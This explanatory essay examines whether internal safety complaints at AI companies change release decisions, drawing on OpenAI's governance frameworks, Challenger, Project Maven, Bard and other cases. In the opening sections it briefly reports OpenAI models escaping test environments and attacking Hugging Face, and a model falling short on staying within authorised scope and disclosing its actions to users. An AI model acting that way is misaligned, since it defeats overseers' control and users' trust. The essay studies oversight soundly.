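# Do company responses to internal AI safety complaints change what gets released?

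## How a safety complaint can reach a release decision

The companies that build advanced AI models mostly decide for themselves when to release them. Some of their employees, who see the models before the public does, warn managers that a model, a product or a way of working is unsafe. Managers have responded by founding teams and committees, writing rules, opening reporting channels and pausing work. Two episodes at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, point in different directions on whether such responses change what the public gets. In the first, two employees emailed executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The workers say no new safeguards followed, and months later OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked another company, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About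 Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report. In the second, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

An *internal safety complaint* is a voluntary warning, made by an employee or contractor inside the company, that a model, product or practice is unsafe. A *routine test finding* is a safety result from an evaluation that the company requires whether or not anyone has raised a concern. The *organisational response* is what the company does after a complaint, from founding a team to dismissing the person who complained. The *release decision* covers only whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards the company makes a model or product available outside the company.

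The emails were plainly a complaint. It is less clear whether a complaint led to the Astra decision. The Times reporters attributed the decision to concerns that researchers raised. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Both accounts can be true, because someone has to decide that a score is bad enough to matter and tell a person with authority, which is close to making a complaint.

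The blurring also happens when the scores are good. A tester might run every required evaluation, see the model pass on each metric and sign the report. She might then tell her manager that the model should not ship, because it keeps looking for ways around its instructions in long conversations, which none of the tests includes. The record would show that the model passed, and her complaint would be lost unless somebody wrote it down.

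A real case from 2024 comes close to this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, OpenAI finished safety testing GPT-4o in one week, and some safety staff felt pressed to rush a new protocol for catastrophic risks to meet management's May launch date. Windows Central reported that, according to sources, the company had sent out invitations to the launch party before the safety team ran its tests. A spokesman acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for the team but denied that the company had cut corners. The staff objected to how little time the testers had, which test scores don't show.

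### From training to launch

A model typically moves from training to evaluation, review by a safety group, a recommendation, an executive decision, board oversight, launch and then monitoring. This section uses OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models capable of severe harm, as an example. Other developers may divide these powers differently, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting its rules in August 2026.

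During training, researchers and engineers can advise, and the managers in charge can slow or stop the work. The written rules apply at this stage mainly to the most capable models. OpenAI classifies dangerous capabilities as "High" if they significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm and "Critical" if they create a new kind of threat. A High model needs adequate safeguards before launch. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI committed to halting development until it had specified what those safeguards should be. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Many complaints about everyday products would fall far below that threshold.

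In the next stage, evaluation, automated tests check whether a model may have reached a threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that should affect how readers interpret the scores. A tester who passed the model but still objects can record her doubt in this report. Her role is only advisory, but the report's readers can give her doubt weight because OpenAI describes its judgement about thresholds as holistic. A concern about a chatbot's persuasiveness would fit badly here because OpenAI handles persuasion under other policies.

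The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can ask for deeper research, such as tests by outside experts, which takes time. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reads a Safeguards Report on the planned protections. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work (which can delay the launch), or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or different launch conditions. The group cannot refuse a launch. It sends its conclusions to management as recommendations, which it must try to keep "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

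The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides and can accept whatever risk remains. That person can also act without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, since OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". Management appoints the group's members and chair, and members serve one-year terms. Even if an employee convinces every member, the group can only make a recommendation, and the chief executive may still launch.

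Only the board of directors can overrule the chief executive on this path. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. But the framework does not require a board vote before a launch. Directors can reverse only decisions they know about, and they may never see a complaint that stops with the executives.

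OpenAI has a second set of rules for the launch itself, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. The company commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless it first adds protections that reduce the risk. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might make that reasoning fail. An employee who can show that one of those conditions has occurred has a much stronger complaint than one who is only generally uneasy. After launch, classifiers (automated filters that flag suspect use) and human reviewers monitor how the model is used. The company lists "employee escalation" among the ways it may learn of a safety incident, along with automated monitoring, user feedback and notification by regulators or the press. Any of these people can advise, and management or the board can then add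 safeguards or withdraw the model.

Under the Preparedness Framework, any employee can, at any stage, report a suspected breach of the rules or a concern about how the company applies them. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and of the safety group's recommendation. OpenAI promises to track and investigate these reports and to correct any problems it substantiates, but it does not promise to hold the launch while it investigates. Under these rules, a complaint can stop a release only if it persuades the chief executive, the chief executive's delegate or the board.

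Some launches also don't go through the review, so there may be no review in which to consider a complaint about a small update. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but it covers an incremental update only if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases.

### What a changed decision looks like

A release decision can change in five ways.

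- Cancellation: the model does not come out. In the Astra case Jain said that the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done, as reported by Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Cancelling one model need not slow the rest. On the day of the announcement a spokesperson said that OpenAI would release further models soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.
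- Delay: the model comes out later. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its work on an earlier model, also called Astra, while still intending to release it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.
- Restricted access: fewer people get the model, or they get less of it. A company can check identities, cap the rate of use, or start with trusted customers and widen the circle.
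- Added safeguards: the same users get the model, but it refuses more requests, or the company monitors their use more closely and blocks accounts.
- Withdrawal after launch: the company takes back a model or a feature that people are already using.

OpenAI's safety group is set up to propose restricted access and added safeguards when it is not satisfied. A complaint that succeeds through that group is therefore more likely to change the terms of a launch than to stop it. This inference rests on the written rules, not on a count of cases. Outsiders have trouble spotting such changes because they seldom know what terms the company first had in mind.

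Other changes affect training or *internal deployment*, the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems before or without public release, but not the release decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections. The standards can also differ. Jain told CNBC that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well, but described an "extremely high bar" only for what it ships to users. A company that withholds a model from the public may therefore still let its staff use it.

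These internal changes can matter as much as a cancelled launch. The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, arose from testing, so refusing to release the models afterwards could not have prevented it. The two employees' complaints were also about testing. The obvious remedy was better monitoring, which OpenAI could in principle have added without changing what it released or to whom. In practice, the launch schedule got in the way. According to DT Next, executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time.

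Outsiders can see much less of this part of the process. Launches are public, and OpenAI publishes safety results with its major ones. But a pause in training, or a new limit on what staff may do with a model, usually becomes known only if the company announces it or someone discloses it.

### Which responses touch a release gate

A *release gate* is a step that a model must pass before release, controlled by a person or body that can stop the release. By this definition, the chief executive's decision is a gate, but the Safety Advisory Group's review is not, because the group cannot stop a release, however much influence it has. The same test can be applied to each kind of organisational response.

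| Response | What it changes directly | Does it touch a release gate? |
|---|---|---|
| New or reorganised safety team | Who does the testing and research | Only if a launch needs the team's approval |
| New committee | Who reviews the evidence | Yes, if it can stop a launch; an advisory committee only informs whoever can |
| Written safety framework | What a model must satisfy before launch | Yes, if it binds the person who decides |
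| Reporting channel or policy | How a warning travels | No, unless an open concern holds up the launch |
| New monitoring or security controls | How the company tests and runs its models | Only if the launch depends on them |
| Pause in training or testing | The pace of development | Indirectly, by moving the launch date |
| Outside assessors | Who else sees the evidence | Only if the launch waits for their findings |
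| Dismissal of the person who complained | Who is left to object | No, though it may silence advice |

Whether a company's response to a complaint changes a release usually depends on other facts, so outsiders can learn little from the announcement alone. Teams are the clearest example. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, and notes that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Even if outsiders knew who was right, they would still have to find out whether any model now faced an easier or harder test before launch. The cost of a response doesn't show whether a release changed either. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring in the summer of 2026 added about 20% in computing overhead, which is a serious expense, but a company can pay it and still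 launch on the planned day.

A company's response to a complaint can also add a check before the release stage. On the day it confirmed the Astra decision, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI wants this documentation to develop into *safety cases*, which are written, evidence-based arguments that a training run or deployment is acceptably safe, but it calls that standard aspirational. Such a rule could stop a dangerous model long before anyone had to decide whether to release it.

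Outside assessors are the newest entry in the table. In November 2026, OpenAI brought in Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Depending on the evaluation, they may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This access is broad, but the first assessments deal with training and internal use, according to an OpenAI passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. There, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they still lack the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

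The arrangement does give employees another party to talk to, but Apollo may not publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

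## How to tell a changed decision from a changed appearance

Five tests help to tell whether a complaint changed a release or only made the company look more careful:

- Order: did the complaint reach the person who decides before the decision?
- Match: does the change deal with what the employee complained about?
- Cost: did the company give up time, revenue or capability?
- Rival causes: could an incident, a regulator, a competitor or a technical fault explain the change just as well?
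- Persistence: does the change still bind later releases, even when executives would rather it did not?

These five adapt *process tracing*, a method social scientists use to work out what caused a single event. They are not an established checklist.

### The tests applied to an imagined complaint

Suppose a tester warns managers that a new chatbot refuses dangerous requests at first but gives in when a user keeps asking.

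The tester's complaint passes the order test if the chief executive reads it on Monday and postpones the launch on Wednesday. It fails if the chief executive had already postponed the launch the Friday before, or if her manager never passed the warning on. Outsiders often get the order wrong because they know when a company announced a decision, but not when it made it. A complaint that arrived between those two dates would look like the cause.

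The company would pass the match test if it retrained the model to keep refusing or limited how long a conversation can last. Appointing an ethics council or checking users' ages would fail the test, even if those were good ideas for other reasons. A bigger step isn't always a better match, since cancelling a launch would not have given the two OpenAI employees the monitoring they wanted.

A company passes the cost test if it ships six weeks late and loses a large customer, but fails if it publishes a list of safety principles and launches on the planned day. Even a company that doesn't care about the complaint can make a gesture that takes little money or effort. But some good fixes also take little money or effort. If an engineer can solve the tester's problem by changing one setting, the company can do what she asked without delaying the release, so a company that fails only this test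 may still have listened.

The delay passes the rival causes test if everything except the complaint favoured launching, as it would if the model had passed its required evaluations, a competitor had just released something similar, and no regulator was asking questions. The delay fails if a newspaper had printed transcripts of the same flaw that week. GPT-6.1 Astra is a hard case because its poor test scores might have stopped the launch on their own. Two causes can also work together. After an incident, executives may know they have to act and get the idea of what to do from an old complaint.

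Persistence takes the longest to check. The company passes if it adds long conversations to its required evaluations, the next model fails them, and the company holds that model back even though the chief executive wants to launch. It fails if the chief executive waives the requirement because the next model is running late. If every later model passes the evaluations easily, outsiders can't tell whether the requirement would have stopped a launch. A company that fails this test may still have changed one launch because of the complaint, but the next employee who raises a concern will have to persuade it all over again.

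### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had worried about these seals for months. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by William Rogers, described in 1986 how the engineers' managers and NASA had responded.

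In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, warned a Thiokol vice-president in writing that the seals could cost lives. Thiokol set up a task force, but its members soon complained that they weren't getting the support they needed. The task force matched Boisjoly's complaint, since it worked on the seals, but it cost little and held up no launches. That summer the Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA responsible for the boosters, also placed a formal launch constraint on the joint. This was officially a release gate, but a Marshall manager waived it for each later flight, so it failed on persistence.

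On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch if the O-rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), because no shuttle had flown with colder ones. Marshall officials challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers asked for a break in the conference call, overruled their engineers and then recommended launching. The engineers had spoken up in time, but the NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the argument, so the warning failed the order test.

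After the Challenger accident, NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months and redesigned the joint. The change was costly and closely matched the engineers' warnings. But the accident explains it at least as well as the warnings do, so it's poor evidence that NASA had become more willing to listen.

### How much each piece of evidence should count

Some of these findings should count for much more than others. In 1997, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four ways that evidence can test an explanation. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) classifies these tests by whether passing is necessary to support the explanation, sufficient, both or neither.

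A *hoop test* is one that an explanation must pass to survive. Timing is an example, because a complaint can't have caused a decision that came before it. Passing doesn't prove much, since many other things also happen before any decision. A *smoking gun* is evidence that would nearly settle the question if found, such as an email in which the chief executive writes that the launch is off because of the tester's memo. The lack of such an email would mean little, because executives don't always write down their reasons. A *straw in the wind*, such as the announcement of a new team, is weak evidence for or against an explanation. *Doubly decisive* evidence confirms one explanation and rules out the others, but outsiders can rarely hope to find it.

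*Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* (2014) points out that this scheme draws informally on Bayesian logic. In Bayesian reasoning, one compares how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true and if it were false. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that at 30 of 100 AI companies, the people who decide on releases take safety complaints seriously. Someone who knows nothing else about a company should put the chance that it is one of the 30 at 30%. After a complaint, 90% of the companies that take complaints seriously announce a new safety team, but so do 70% of the others, because a new team looks good. A costly delay is rarer, happening at 60% of the companies that take complaints seriously and 20% of the others.

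| What the company does | Companies where complaints carry weight (30) | Other companies (70) | New chance that complaints carry weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces a new team | 27 | 49 | 27 in 76, about 36% |
| Announces no team | 3 | 21 | 3 in 24, about 13% |
| Accepts a costly delay | 18 | 14 | 18 in 32, about 56% |
| Accepts no delay | 12 | 56 | 12 in 68, about 18% |

If *p* is the starting probability that complaints carry weight, and the evidence turns up with probability *a* where they do and *b* where they don't, the new probability is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). The size of the change depends mostly on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is about 1.3 for the new team and 3 for the delay.

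Announcing a team raises the probability that the company listens only from 30% to about 36%. The delay raises it to about 56%, a big change but still close to even odds. With these numbers, not announcing a team is stronger evidence than announcing one, because almost every company that listens would have announced one.

A delay can be much weaker evidence that a company listens to complaints if something else could have caused it. Suppose a public security breach came first, and that after such a breach 90% of the companies that listen would delay, along with 80% of the others. The delay then raises the belief that the company listens to only about 33%. Similarly, if one publicity plan produced a new team, committee and set of principles, the three together are hardly better evidence than any one of them.

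### Why a company might build a team that changes nothing

Sociologists call the gap between an organisation's formal rules and what it does in practice *decoupling*. They first applied the idea in the 1970s, to organisations such as schools and hospitals. An organisation sets up certain policies and departments because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them. Following them closely would get in the way of daily work, so it keeps the structure but avoids looking too hard at the results. For example, a hospital might record how many patients it treats but not how many it cures.

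Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, describe two forms of decoupling. In one, people ignore the policy. For example, an AI company might require a safety review that teams skip whenever they are in a hurry. In the other, people follow the policy, but it does little to achieve its stated purpose. Every team might hold its review and receive a careful report, but every model still launches on the planned day. The second form is harder to spot because the paperwork is in order. Neither form requires anyone to be dishonest, and the reviewers may believe completely in their work.

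The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how companies responded to American civil rights law. The law banned discrimination but didn't clearly define it, so organisations had to define it and measure their own compliance, according to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, which summarises her 1992 article. *Symbolic compliance* means having policies and offices that signal obedience to a law, whether or not they achieve its purpose. Edelman (2016) also examined how courts defer to such compliance. Similarly, a company that sets the thresholds in its own AI safety framework and decides whether a model has crossed them can follow its rules perfectly even if they require very little.

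These structures can gain force over time, though, which is a good reason not to dismiss them. A company may create a safety office for show and then staff it with people who take the job seriously. Employees can also quote a published rule. Ali and colleagues think that determined staff can sometimes realign policy and practice, and they reject the view that corporate ethics work is simply a front. It may therefore be fair to wait for a few launches before judging a new committee.

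Reorganisations are just as hard to interpret at first. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) recounts that when Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams, it said it had moved individual workers into the product teams. Ethics staff on a product team might hear about problems sooner, or they might lose the independence to object.

### What researchers have found about internal warnings

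The most encouraging evidence comes from company hotlines. Welch and Stubben (2020), in *Throw out your assumptions about whistleblowing*, studied more than two million internal reports by employees of over 1,000 listed American companies. They found that companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits, smaller legal settlements and fewer fines. They think all companies have problems, and that more reports mostly means employees trust management enough to raise those problems.

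Their earlier analysis covered more than 900 companies. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a one-standard-deviation increase in use of a reporting system (a typical difference between companies) was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and 8.9% less paid in settlements. Over three years, the figures were 6.9% and 20.4%. The researchers found no sign that heavier internal use was associated with more reports to regulators.

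These are associations, and the companies that used their systems most were also more profitable and better governed, so they might have faced fewer lawsuits anyway. NAVEX, which supplied the data, sells hotline systems and so has an interest in the result. The main problem in applying the finding to AI releases is that the reports covered matters such as harassment, theft, accounting and workplace safety. A manager can usually discipline a thief without delaying a product, but employees who complain about a model's safety are often asking the company to hold back a product it wants to sell.

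Welch and Stubben also found that reports with few details were particularly useful for avoiding lawsuits and fines. Compliance officers told them that some employees write very little at first because they want to find someone they can trust, then explain the rest in conversation. This makes the match test harder to apply to AI companies, because outsiders may see only a leaked two-line email about a complaint that the employee later spent an hour explaining to her manager.

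Ali and colleagues came closer to the question of releases. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Coworkers were generally friendly to the responsible AI staff and said they wanted to help, but trouble started when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled time and money, and they often called in the ethics staff only after the model had finished training, when changes were most disruptive. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would back the team if it got in the way of a launch.

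The staff also struggled to prove their case in numbers. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement described having to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams. With that much turnover, a safeguard can fail to persist without anyone deciding to drop it, because the manager who agreed to it moves on and the next one has never heard of it.

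A small minority of interviewees described a stronger arrangement. Their companies required an impact assessment at the start of a product's development, and a committee then had to approve any sensitive use. The interviewees who had this kind of review mostly liked it. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of an AI ethics team at their own company.

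The outcome also depends on what the employee complains about. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people about ethical concerns with software they had been asked to work on, and interviewed 21 of them. Concerns about bugs were the easiest to resolve, because the company usually wanted the software to work anyway. One engineer raised a problem with simulations used for construction cranes, and his company investigated and found a data entry error. Concerns about a whole product or business were much harder to resolve. An engineer at a payday lender felt there was no point in objecting, because he would have been asking the founders to close the company.

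Even a small fix could fail if it cost money or annoyed a client. One engineer noticed that rounding off a property's location could wrongly deny people insurance, and he suggested adding a third answer, "check further", for properties near the boundary. The client said she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work. Firm refusals sometimes worked. Another engineer thought a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients. He told his manager to write him up or fire him, and management reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Resignations had mixed results. One contractor heard that the client had cancelled the project after he left, while another respondent said the company hired someone else.

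Some employees succeeded by hiding their real concern. A machine learning researcher worried that a system for identifying faces would lead to surveillance and bias. He told his managers that the team didn't have enough people to build it, and they switched to the easier task of checking whether two pictures showed the same person. One person interviewed by Ali and colleagues said she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and talked about making a better product instead. Records of such cases would list staffing or quality as the reason for the change, so anyone applying the rival causes test to them would wrongly conclude that the ethical concern had made no difference.

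Both studies have narrow samples. Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns, so they couldn't estimate how common any concern was, and only one of their interviewees was working at a large technology company. More recent evidence suggests that many concerns never become complaints. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) covers a 2024 survey of 421 software developers by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. More than half said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and IT Brew reports that most would ignore a compromising situation.

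None of these researchers counted how often a complaint changed a launch, so we can't use their work to estimate a success rate for AI companies. Their work does make it plausible that a warning succeeds more often when the fix is small, comes early and doesn't threaten the launch date.

### Which complaints become public

Counting the cases in the news won't give that rate either. Leaks tend to be about ignored complaints, because employees usually have no reason to talk to a journalist if their manager fixed the problem. Company announcements tend to be about successful complaints, because companies like to describe the times they listened and held back a model. Many other successes leave no public trace, such as when a tester mentions a flaw, an engineer fixes it that afternoon, and the model launches on time.

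These habits can badly distort the public record. In another invented example, a company receives 100 complaints and acts on 50 of them, a true rate of 50%. If ten of the ignored complaints leak and the company announces two of its successes, the public sees twelve cases and concludes that the company acts on about 17% of complaints. If the company instead announces ten successes and strict confidentiality agreements keep all but two of the ignored complaints secret, it seems to act on about 83%.

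Researchers also have trouble finding people who will talk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined mentioned non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The refusals could bias the results in either direction, because people at the most secretive companies may have had the worst experiences or may have had little to complain about.

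Disasters produce much better records of internal objections, but only of those that failed to prevent the disaster. The engineers' arguments against launching Challenger became public because seven people died and a commission questioned the witnesses. If NASA had postponed a launch after similar objections, it would have drawn far less attention.

It would be easier to tell whether complaints change releases if a company kept a dated log of every safety complaint, including the ones it rejected, and let an outsider compare randomly chosen entries with the launch records. The outsider could then check whether a release changed after the complaint, whether the change addressed it, and what the company gave up to make the change. More leaks and announcements wouldn't solve the problem, because employees and companies would still choose which complaints to make public.

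## 2018 to early 2024: complaints at Google and Microsoft

### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

In September 2017 Google signed a contract with the US Department of Defense to work on Project Maven, a programme that used AI to analyse military drone footage. Thousands of employees later signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. They asked him to cancel the project and to "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy against ever building warfare technology, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018).

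The employees objected to how a customer would use Google's technology rather than warning that a model was faulty. Choosing who gets a technology is still part of a release decision, and in this case Google changed its decision.

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, at first defended the contract at a company-wide meeting, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. Several employees resigned in protest (Fortune, 2026). Then, on 1 June 2018, Greene told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

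There is good evidence that the protest contributed to Google's decision not to renew the contract. The letter was public by early April, about two months before the decision. Fox Business' *Google won't renew controversial drone project with Pentagon amid employee backlash* relays a report that Greene gave the backlash as the reason. That would be nearly conclusive if the unnamed people who described the meeting got it right. Google had clearly hoped to continue after the first 18 months. The Intercept (2018) found that it expected the project to grow to $250 million a year, even though executives had played it down as a $9 million contract. Greene also reportedly told staff that Google had "always said this was an 18-month contract" (The Washington Times, 2018), which makes it sound as if the work was simply ending on schedule. The end date allowed Google to leave without breaking a contract,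 but it doesn't explain why Google wanted to leave.

Bad publicity is harder to rule out as a cause. The Intercept reported that Google had tried to conceal the contract by working through another company. Outside critics also objected once the news broke, and nobody can say whether the letter would have worked if it had stayed private. The employees also got less than they asked for, because Google let the contract expire instead of cancelling it.

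Google responded to their second request six days later, when Pichai published a set of AI Principles. Google promised not to use AI for weapons or to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Won’t Use Artificial Intelligence for Weapons*, though it would keep working with the military in other areas. Pichai described the principles as "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions, Coldewey (2018) reported in *Google introduces 'AI principles' that prohibit its use in weapons*. The employees had asked for a policy that Google would enforce. But Pichai didn't specify how anyone would hold the company to the principles, as CBS News pointed out in *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, so the employees had to trust Google to enforce them.

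On 4 February 2025, less than seven years after making the pledge, Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025). Jersey Evening Post (2025) reported that two executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, cited global competition for AI leadership and an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape". The old text had also ruled out technologies whose purpose broke accepted principles of international law and human rights. In the new text, Google promises only to use due diligence to "align with" such principles. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls this commitment almost meaningless.

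A second staff protest, in April 2026, failed. More than 580 employees signed a letter urging Pichai to keep Google's AI out of classified military work. A day later, Google confirmed that the Pentagon could use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web. The missing pledge may explain the failure, but far fewer people also signed than in 2018, and two competitors, OpenAI and xAI, had already agreed to similar terms. The letter also came very late. Google amended its contract on the Monday the letter appeared, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, whereas the Maven protesters had almost a year before the contract they opposed ran out.

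Google still kept some limits, though. In February 2026, a year after dropping its written pledge, it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, following an internal ethics review. The Next Web interprets this as a distinction between selling general access to a model and building a particular weapon, but doubts that the distinction means much on a classified network. The withdrawal shows that some caution about weapons outlasted the pledge, although employees can no longer cite the pledge when they object.

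### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led a team at Google that studied the ethics of AI. In 2020 they worked with outside academics on a paper about large language models, the kind of system that would later power ChatGPT. The paper warned that these models absorb prejudices from the internet text they learn from, use a lot of energy, and write so fluently that readers may think the models understand the text they produce.

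Google's managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the employees' names off it. They said the paper ignored relevant research and that reviewers had received it too late. Gebru set out conditions for staying at the company, and in December 2020 Google told her it was accepting her resignation. Gebru said Google had fired her. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* also describes her departure as a firing. In February 2021, Google dismissed Mitchell, who had been looking for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said Mitchell had broken its code of conduct and moved confidential files out of the company. More of the department's leaders then left, according to Platformer.

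Google promised to change how it reviewed its researchers' papers and how it handled sensitive departures. In 2021 it also pledged to double the number of employees studying AI ethics, according to Digital Trends. These promises addressed the dispute over the paper better than they addressed its contents. A fairer review might have let Gebru publish, but it would not have required Google to address bias in a language model before putting it into a product.

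There is no public evidence that Google changed a product decision because of the paper. Google didn't offer the general public a chatbot based on a large language model until 2023. The paper may have contributed to that caution, but Google also had a profitable search engine and a reputation for accuracy to protect, and either could explain it without the paper. The paper's effect is also hard to test because it criticised a whole line of research, not a particular launch. The clearer effect was on who remained to object, since both leaders of the team had been gone for two years by the time Google was preparing its own chatbot.

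### The Bard launch review

That chatbot was Bard, which Google built in a hurry after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In February 2023 an employee wrote in an internal message, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Almost 7,000 people saw it, and many agreed, according to Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation. Bard had reportedly given testers scuba-diving and plane-landing advice that could have led to serious injury or death.

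In March, two reviewers in Google's Responsible Innovation group formally recommended blocking Bard's launch in a risk evaluation, because they thought it still made dangerous or false statements despite its safeguards. According to Business Insider India, people familiar with the process told the New York Times that Jen Gennai, the group's director, removed the recommendation from the document and played down the risks.

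Gennai gave a different account. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the analysis to a committee of senior product, research and business leaders, who decided that a limited, experimental launch was appropriate. InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a "Pathological Liar"* reports that she also told Bloomberg the decision wasn't hers alone.

The accounts conflict over whether Gennai played down the risks, but they may not conflict over the recommendation, because she could have passed on a longer list of risks and still left out the advice against launching. Whether the committee saw that advice matters for the order test. If the committee saw it and rejected it, the complaint came before the decision but did not change it. If Gennai removed it, the committee may never have known that the people who examined Bard most closely wanted to stop the launch,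 much as NASA's top officials never heard about the argument over Challenger's O-rings. In either case, the reviewers could not block the launch themselves.

Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, starting with people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain. It called the chatbot an experiment and warned users that it might give inaccurate information. Outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers made the launch more cautious unless someone publishes the launch plan from before the review. The reviewers could reasonably see the waiting list and warnings as a partial answer to their concerns, but Google had already been testing Bard with a smaller group, and companies often launch new products gradually.

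The released version still had the kind of fault they had described. Fortune (2023) reported on an outside test, published about two weeks after the launch, in which Bard went along with false claims in 96 cases and in 78 of those gave no sign that the claim was disputed. When a tester spelled Covid as "C0v1d", Bard wrote that the government had invented the disease to control people. The testers were trying to get bad answers, so their results don't show how often an ordinary user would see one.

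Bloomberg also reported that Google had told its ethics staff "not to get in the way" of generative AI tools, according to 9to5Google. A Google spokesman responded that the company was still investing in the teams that applied its AI Principles. Both could be true, because a company can hire more reviewers while giving them less power to delay a product.

### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft was in an even greater hurry. It had invested heavily in OpenAI and was putting OpenAI's models into its search engine and office software. Platformer reported that Microsoft had told investors each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

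Microsoft's ethics and society team helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. It was largest in 2020, with about 30 members. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of them elsewhere and left about seven. John Montgomery, the vice-president who announced the change, told the team that the pressure from Microsoft's leaders to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly was "very very high", according to a recording that Platformer obtained. An employee asked him to reconsider. He declined, but promised that the team wasn't going away and said that more of the work would be done inside the product teams. On 6 March 2023 Microsoft eliminated the remaining team.

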